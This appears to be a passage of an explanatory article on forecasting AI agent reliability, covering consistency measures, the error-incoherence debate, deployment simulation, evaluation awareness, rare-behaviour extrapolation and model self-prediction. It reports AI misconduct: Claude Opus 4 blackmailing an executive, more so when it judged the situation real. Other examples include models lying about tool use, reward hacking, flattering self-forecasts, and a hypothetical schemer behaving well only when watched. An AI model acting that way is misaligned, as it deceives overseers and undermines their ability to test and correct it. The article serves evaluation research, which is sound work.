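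The ratio can miss some sensitivity to wording. An agent that solved half the tasks only in their original form and the other half only when rephrased would score a perfect 1. The rephrased tasks also aren't always equivalent to the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rephrased version asks about Paris, which saves the agent a step.

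Most models scored close to 1 when the testers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or rewriting dates. The tool-failure test was mild, however. The testing software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore have seen an error in only $0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3$, or 2.1%, of its calls.

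### Confidence improved more than consistency

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. Calibration, or how well these ratings matched actual performance, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, while consistency had improved little. But Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, every model was badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models were somewhat less so.

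An agent's calibration can improve even if its consistency doesn't, because it can accurately report how unreliable it is. But if it reports 60% confidence every time, its reports don't help a travel office choose which bookings to check. For that, the agent's confidence has to be higher when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues call this *discrimination* and measure it by how often a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

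On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and it was worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models, keeping only the high-confidence runs still did no better than keeping runs at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

Grading errors can distort these results. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration was much better on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, but consistency didn't reliably improve, so faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the inconsistency.

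The remaining measures concern harm. The team used GPT-4o to find broken rules in the τ-bench logs, such as a skipped identity check, and rate their severity. The newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The team left harm out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

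Over the two years of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study covers only these two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might give different results. It also ran the agents at temperature zero, which may overstate their reliability in practice, since people often use higher temperatures to get better results.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

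Rabanser and colleagues counted how often runs agree, whether or not they succeed. Hägele and colleagues looked only at errors and asked whether they were consistent or scattered. They wanted to know whether a capable AI system is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

They split a model's average squared error into two parts:

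$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Suppose a booking agent should buy a €250 fare. If it always buys one for €270, its squared error is $20^2=400$, and all of it is bias. If it buys a €230 fare half the time and a €270 fare the other half, its squared error is still 400, but the average fare is €250, so all of the error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

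The study, from an Anthropic research programme, tested models current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

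Errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also compared runs of the *same* task that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The two groups had similar success rates, but the errors in the longer runs were much more scattered. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

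*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the pattern within a task. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only one or two answers, while a long chain can justify several. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This matters for understanding why models err, but a forecaster can use the correlation under either explanation, because an unusually long run is a reason to expect that another attempt may go wrong differently.

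When the researchers averaged $E$ answers from o4-mini, the variance also fell, roughly in proportion to $1/E$. A travel office could similarly ask for five itineraries and compare them before paying for one, but it couldn't do this with the payment itself, which is made only once.

### Does scale make errors more scattered?

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered as those of smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target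 before they learned to reach it reliably.

The measure itself may account for part of the effect of size. For software tasks, the study scores each test as passed or failed. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

A model that gets better at a test it sometimes fails will therefore show *more* error-incoherence, even when its results become more consistent.

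| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.9 |

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds a similar problem in the multiple-choice results. The main measure there uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared errors. When a model simply picks an answer, error-incoherence on one question comes to approximately

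$$\frac{1-m}{1-g}$$

where $m$ is the share of runs that give the most common answer and $g$ is the share that give the right one. Suppose a model picks the right answer in 4 runs out of 10 and the same wrong answer in the other 6. Its error-incoherence is $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67. If it improves to 6 right answers out of 10, the right answer becomes the most common one and error-incoherence jumps to 1. It stays at 1 even if the model improves to 99 out of 100.

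In the paper's repeat measurements, error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest, but four alternative measures all fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This weakens the claim that larger models fail less coherently. The finding about longer runs is harder to explain in the same way, because on the software tasks models generally failed more tests when they took more actions, and lower success rates would ordinarily reduce error-incoherence.

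These re-measurements also used fairly old models. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer ones, but their measure of outcome consistency includes successes as well as errors, so it can't show how error-incoherence has changed. Their results do show that large differences between runs remained in the spring of 2026.

### What scattered errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reasonable argument for this is that a very capable agent with the wrong goal should know which action serves that goal best and keep choosing it, as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. Its failures would then be consistent, so scattered errors from a capable agent are some evidence against its having such a goal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong who defended this reasoning still thought the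 study was extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by a user called RobertM, objects, among other things, that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has very high error-incoherence, yet it almost never errs and could be extremely effective. One of the study's authors replied that this would still be a better position to be in, because any goal the model wrongly pursued would vary between copies and over time.

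RobertM also distinguishes bias caused by a model's lack of ability from bias caused by its inclinations. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably misunderstood the chemistry. Most of the study's tasks measure errors of this kind, so they provide little evidence about goals. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that variance lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

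The authors conceded that they had overstated some implications and revised their summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". An earlier abstract called the measure "incoherence", which suggests an agent with no stable aims.

Error-incoherence also depends heavily on how common the behaviour is in the situation that the testers chose. Suppose a booking agent passes a traveller's passport number to a stranger in 2% of its runs. If we count each run without a disclosure as a success, the formula for tests gives an error-incoherence of 98%, whether the agent leaks the number by accident or deliberately sells it in a few runs chosen at random. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs in the experiment by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, so the same formula would give it an error-incoherence of only 4%.

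The authors replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the schemer pursues that outcome. If it behaves well whenever it might be watched, the tests will record only its ordinary mistakes, which may well be scattered.

The study also leaves out errors caused by a badly chosen reward. It reports that its tasks had no serious fault of this kind, and it predicts that where the reward is wrong, bias will dominate as models become more capable. For example, an agent that has learned to forge confirmation emails would do so reliably. The study therefore concludes that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, which follows from its argument even if its prediction about accidents is wrong.

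An agent can even vary its actions *because* it has a steady aim. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, as in the penny game. The 70 shortest routes across the five-by-five grid would also look inconsistent if compared move by move.

Errors can therefore look steady or scattered depending on what the observer records. Suppose an agent should book a particular fare directly with the airline, but in ten runs it books ten different fares, all through the same reseller. If the observer records the fare, the agent gives ten different answers, all wrong, so error-incoherence is $0.9/1$, or 90%. If she records the seller, error-incoherence is zero because the agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

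## How well can a model's behaviour be forecast from tests, self-reports and other models?

An agent may act differently each time, so most useful forecasts are of rates, such as how often during a month of use a model will falsely claim to have finished a task. A forecaster can estimate such a rate from several sources, each with information the others lack.

| Source | What it draws on | What it may miss |
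|---|---|---|
| Tests | The model's behaviour in chosen situations | How it behaves when the situation is real |
| An earlier model's record | Real use on a large scale | Whatever training has changed since |
| The model's own account | General knowledge of AI systems, and perhaps some access to its own workings | Habits it can't describe |
| Other models | Measured behaviour in the same situations | Whatever is peculiar to this model |
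| People | Experience of using models | Failures nobody has met yet |
| Trained predictors | Many past cases with known results | Cases unlike those |

Researchers have scored these sources with different measures, so we can't rank them all on one scale. The fairest comparisons come from studies that tried several sources on the same question.

### Replaying real conversations

Safety tests often use prompts that people wrote or selected because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Such prompts can reveal that a model is capable of some behaviour, but not how often ordinary users will meet it. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to estimate that frequency by replaying recent conversations with a new model. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

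1. Sample real conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

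The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. A grading model checked them for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The team made its forecasts retrospectively for the earlier models, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had improved the simulation after that model's release.

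A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation, in nine categories of forbidden content, with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the tests in 7 (54%). Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave any unsafe answers in the tests, so the tests predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

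The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of ten counts equally for common and rare behaviour. But some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knows only which kinds are common will also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88, while repeating the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have given about 0.87.

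The team had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than that simple forecast, but the results didn't support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this pattern to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much.

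Four categories show how widely the results varied:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A model is *calculator hacking* when it uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, but the real rate tripled, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21.

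To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again inside the simulator. A perfect simulator would have produced the same rates as real use. The rates often differed, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Using conversations from an older model mattered less. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

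Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those using recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

### From one reply to a long run

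The ChatGPT study regenerates only one reply per conversation. An agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls, and each may change the results of later ones. For example, if a booking agent buys the last seat on a flight, the simulator must then show that flight as full. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would avoid this problem but could do real harm.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. The imitator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A second model then saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected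 from guessing. When the imitator didn't have these aids, the second model picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs.

This is good evidence of realism, but only for the final turn of a run. If a simulator makes a small mistake early in a run of several hundred actions, the agent may take a different path from there on, and the forecast will describe a run that would never have happened. In preliminary experiments, the team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a conversation, but chat depends much less on the effects of earlier actions than agentic work does.

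### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes test results a weaker guide to how the model will behave in real use, because the model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

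Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations that it takes for real use, and never in those it takes for a test. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, the rates are

$$\text{in tests: } 0.01\times 2\%=0.02\%\qquad\text{in use: } 0.9462\times 2\%\approx1.9\%$$

Users would see the behaviour about 95 times as often as the testers did. More tests of the same kind would measure the 0.02% rate more precisely but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 1.9%.

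That example assumes that the model always considers whether it is in a test and changes its behaviour accordingly. GPT-5.2's unprompted remarks about being tested appeared in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also notice a test and carry on as before. But its behaviour can depend heavily on whether it thinks the situation is real. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it concluded that the situation was real.

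Replayed conversations look much more natural. On all three of the study's measures, evaluation awareness in the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use. But replaying ordinary conversations seldom puts a model in a situation where it could do something very harmful, such as sabotaging its own shutdown. Testers have to construct those situations, which makes them easier to recognise as tests.

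### Behaviour too rare to observe

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for signs of risk in queries that hadn't yet caused a failure.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's reply will show the behaviour in question. Suppose a model refuses a request for a poison recipe 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once. A tester who samples one reply will almost certainly record the query as safe, but a tester who samples thousands can measure the 0.1% risk. For some behaviours, the tester can instead calculate the elicitation probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word.

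The method then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the risk of the worst query among $n$. The forecasts assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

The forecaster fits the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The form of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.

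Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%, or $10^{-2}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. According to the formula, it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Risk of the worst query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
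| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 25.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Their method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

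The same curve also predicts the chance that at least one of the queries will get a harmful reply. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries.

The method assumes that the queries in the test come from the same source as those in later use. This assumption can fail when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it. The forecast can also be wrong when the assumption holds. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains a trick that works half of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including it, and the other queries may give no hint that it exists. Among 100,000 queries we would expect two with the trick, so the true risk of the worst query would probably be 50%, however low the forecast. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as the test contained,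 while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

Measuring tiny elicitation probabilities by sampling is expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a cheaper way, called importance sampling. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, samples replies from that version, and corrects for the change:

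$$P(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}[o\text{ is harmful}]\,\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\right]$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability of reply $o$ under the original model and $q(o)$ is its probability under the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times less likely under the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 1 in 20,000. A tester sampling directly from the original model would need about 20,000 replies to see one. But if the original model's harmful replies are mostly of a kind that the unsafe version rarely gives, an ordinary-sized sample from the unsafe version will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

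### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model what it would do takes almost no effort, and a forecaster can ask about situations that no test covers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) checked how well the answers predict behaviour, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. It covered six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones, from six labs in total. The leading models were each run with and without reasoning, which made 12 entries.

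Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under a range of conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. The model forecasts its own rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. It therefore scores well if it forecasts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, so it scored zero.

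| Basis of the forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
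| Its answer about AI agents in general after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| What other models said about themselves after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did at least as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about themselves. Their answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly answer from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Leading models showed no clear advantage in knowing their own tendencies, though a small one remains possible.

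The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering forecast. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' forecasts for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower if they had seen the exact questions. A model's claim that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

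Models can also be asked to forecast their own ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. These estimates are forecasts, unlike the confidence ratings that agents gave after finishing tasks. Every model was overconfident, although newer Claude models were less so.

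### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Earlier experiments looked more promising. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple properties of replies they hadn't yet given, such as whether the number they would choose to continue a sequence would be even. Models did poorly without training on this task. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

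Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is more capable and had been trained on Llama's behaviour. They took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Models couldn't reliably predict properties of long replies, such as stories, and an agent's run is even longer.

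*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out another possible explanation for the comparison's result. If two models learned from different data or learn in different ways, each may, without introspecting, predict itself better than the other does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related finding, that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and each model is most similar to itself. It concludes that models do predict themselves better, because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this needn't involve awareness of their own processing. A forecaster can use the advantage whatever its cause, provided it extends to the behaviour she cares about.

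So far, the success of training models to predict their own behaviour doesn't seem to extend to broad tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to predict the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The gains didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report the properties of a single reply because it computes them while producing that reply, whereas no single computation contains its rate of sycophancy across fifty subjects. This hypothesis would explain both their results and those of Binder and colleagues.

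Explanations of particular decisions seem to be more informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

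$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, it achieves a fifth of the possible improvement. In the results, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best recent evidence that models can provide information about themselves that outsiders can't.

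But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, giving a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A forecaster who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again. Mayne and colleagues tested short decisions about similar cases, so their results don't show that an agent can explain how it will behave over a long run.

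Testing an explanation by changing the situation is often more reliable than judging how plausible it sounds. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that runs such tests on odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For instance, Gemma-3-27B was given a random-number function whose two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", and it misdescribed the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

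The researchers then asked other models to predict the effects of such changes from the original conversation. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions or labelled features gave the predictors no measurable help. The tools often detected both the feature that the change would remove and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Training models on the results of past changes improved their predictions about themselves, including in settings the training hadn't covered. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models did this by introspection, and they note that anyone with access to the model could make the change and see what happens.

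### Using other models as a guide

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the most accurate forecast of a model's behaviour under each condition was the average rate for the other models under that condition, with no data from the model itself. This works because conditions tend to affect most models in similar ways. If other models give in to pushback more often on law than on arithmetic, a new model probably will too.

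The mean correlation was 0.53, but correlations varied widely between evaluations. Predictions based on other models' behaviour had a correlation of 0.89 for reward hacking, 0.83 for success on academic questions, and −0.09 for one of the two evaluations built on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in academic success is specific to each model, compared with about 97% of the variation in whether agents follow policy. Other models' behaviour is therefore a good guide to which situations are difficult, but not to habits that vary from model to model.

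Asking the model about itself didn't fill this gap, since none of its answers had a correlation above 0.15 with its behaviour on that evaluation. Testing it in similar situations didn't either. The researchers had a language model write new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then measured how the target model behaved in them. Across all nine evaluations, behaviour in the new scenarios had a mean correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original ones, although the correlation was 0.56 for the evaluation about agentic misalignment. Even a direct test can therefore forecast behaviour poorly if its situations only resemble the ones that matter.

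The average of other models is a useful baseline, as is the previous model's record in the OpenAI study. A developer who claims that a new test predicts behaviour should show that it does better than these simple baselines. A raw correlation can't show this, as the figures of 0.88 and 0.87 for GPT-5.4 illustrate.

### People's forecasts

Few studies have directly measured how well people forecast model behaviour, and their results are discouraging. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reviews two. In one, by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed at a task. The other found that people's predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable. This is plausible, because once a system can do many of the hard tasks that weaker systems fail at, its remaining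 failures are difficult to guess.

Teaching people where a model fails has also proved difficult. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines a method that finds patterns in a model's failures and warns users about them. An attempt in 2023 didn't make people more accurate when they worked with a model. But accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a user can correctly foresee that the model will fail at a problem and still get the answer wrong if she can't solve it herself. The paper therefore also measures how well users anticipate the model's successes and failures.

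Experts in the field don't necessarily do better, at least when they forecast research results rather than a particular model's behaviour. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts saw pairs of ideas for improving language models and predicted which idea in each pair would work better in experiments. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. The paper's own system, built for the task, got 64.4%, or 29 pairs. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system's lead is less secure than it looks.

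### Predictors trained for the job

A predictor trained on many cases with known outcomes can pick up regularities that neither people nor the model being predicted can state. *General Scales* describes earlier work in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's success on individual questions. In another study, trained predictors outperformed the models' own confidence across more than 100 tasks.

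*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained forecasters to read one of a model's reasoning runs and predict two things: how sensitive its answer was to changes in parts of the input, and how consistently it would give the same answer if it ran again. The table gives the rank correlations between forecast and result for Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model:

| Forecaster | Sensitivity to the input | Consistency between runs |
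|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The trained forecaster and the two large general models read the same runs, so the trained forecaster's advantage came from what it had learned about how such runs turn out. The trained forecaster was also far cheaper to use. In another comparison, OLMo-3-7B-Think read its own run and did substantially worse than all three.

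General ability helps even less in forecasting the effects of future training. *Alignment Forecasting*, the benchmark of fine-tuning side effects, asked leading models directly whether training on a dataset would make a particular failure more common. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast the effects on themselves did worse than chance.

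The benchmark's own forecaster combines four numbers in a simple statistical formula:

- how often the failure has followed training in the past
- how consistently the new data pushes a model towards that failure
- how strongly the data pushes it towards its most likely failure of any kind
- how often the original model already shows the failure

A language model estimates the second and third numbers by reading the data, and the weights for all four are fitted to past results. The fitted formula gives far more weight to how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind than to how strongly it pushes towards the specific failure. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, the forecaster gives the first a higher probability 80% of the time.

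The forecaster's Brier score is 0.134. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have scored $0.22\times0.78\approx0.17$, and using the data reduced the error by about a fifth. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers in its prompt tests whether a general model can combine them as well as the formula does. The test cases involved stronger models and different datasets from those in the forecaster's training, which is closer to a developer's real problem than a test on familiar cases. However, the benchmark measures each failure with multiple-choice questions, so the forecaster has learned to predict only which answer a model picks from a list. A model that picks the sycophantic answer may not flatter users in open conversation.

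## How should an AI system be assessed for predictability?

An assessment has to state who is forecasting, what resources they have, and which behaviour they are forecasting, because predictability depends on what the forecaster knows and can compute. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, proposes a formal measure that accounts for all of these.

### The best forecast within a budget

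The paper calls a result *valid* if it meets whatever standard the assessor cares about, such as a correct booking or a journey without an accident. It defines a system's *unpredictability* as the lowest expected loss that any forecaster in a chosen family can reach:

$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal F_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S\big(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\big]$$

- $i$ is the task, $s$ the system and $u$ the user. The expectation is an average over the mixture of these that the assessor expects in practice.
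- $V$ is the validity of the result. In the simplest case it is 1 for a valid result and 0 for an invalid one, and $v$ is the value that actually occurs.
- $\hat p$ is the forecaster, which gives a probability for each possible value of $V$.
- $S$ is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.
- $\mathcal F_b$ is the family of forecasters that cost no more than a budget $b$ to train and run.

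The paper's six imaginary driving systems show why the family of formulas matters. Someone who knows only that each system succeeds 62.5% of the time will have a loss of $0.625\times0.375$, or about 0.23, on any of them. Formulas that use one feature of the journey lower the loss for two of the systems, and formulas that use two features lower it for two more. Neither kind lowers it for the last two, though a larger family might.

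An assessor can't try every forecaster in a large family, so she finds an upper limit on $\mathbb{Q}$. She also has to score the forecaster she chooses on fresh cases. If she picks the best of 100 forecasters and reports its score on the cases she used to pick it, some of its advantage over the others will be luck.

A system's users also forecast what it will do. Dreyfuss and Raux ran experiments in which ordinary people predicted when an AI system would succeed. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, which they could have matched by answering 50% every time, while a calibrated predictor scored 0.15. People distrusted the system after one mistake on a question that seemed easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. If users decide what to delegate, the assessor should measure how well they can forecast the system, even if its engineers could do much better.

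### Three agents with the same success rate

Suppose a fifth of a travel office's requests involve a train connection. One booking agent fails on all of these and succeeds on everything else. A second agent fails on a random fifth of its runs, whatever the request. A third agent always succeeds on domestic trips, which make up half of the requests, and succeeds 60% of the time on foreign ones. All three succeed 80% of the time overall.

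| Agent | Best Brier score from the average alone | Best Brier score from the type of request |
|---|---|---|
| Fails only on train connections | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fails on 40% of foreign trips | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Fails at random | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In general, if $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}\big[p_t(1-p_t)\big]+\operatorname{Var}(p_t)$$

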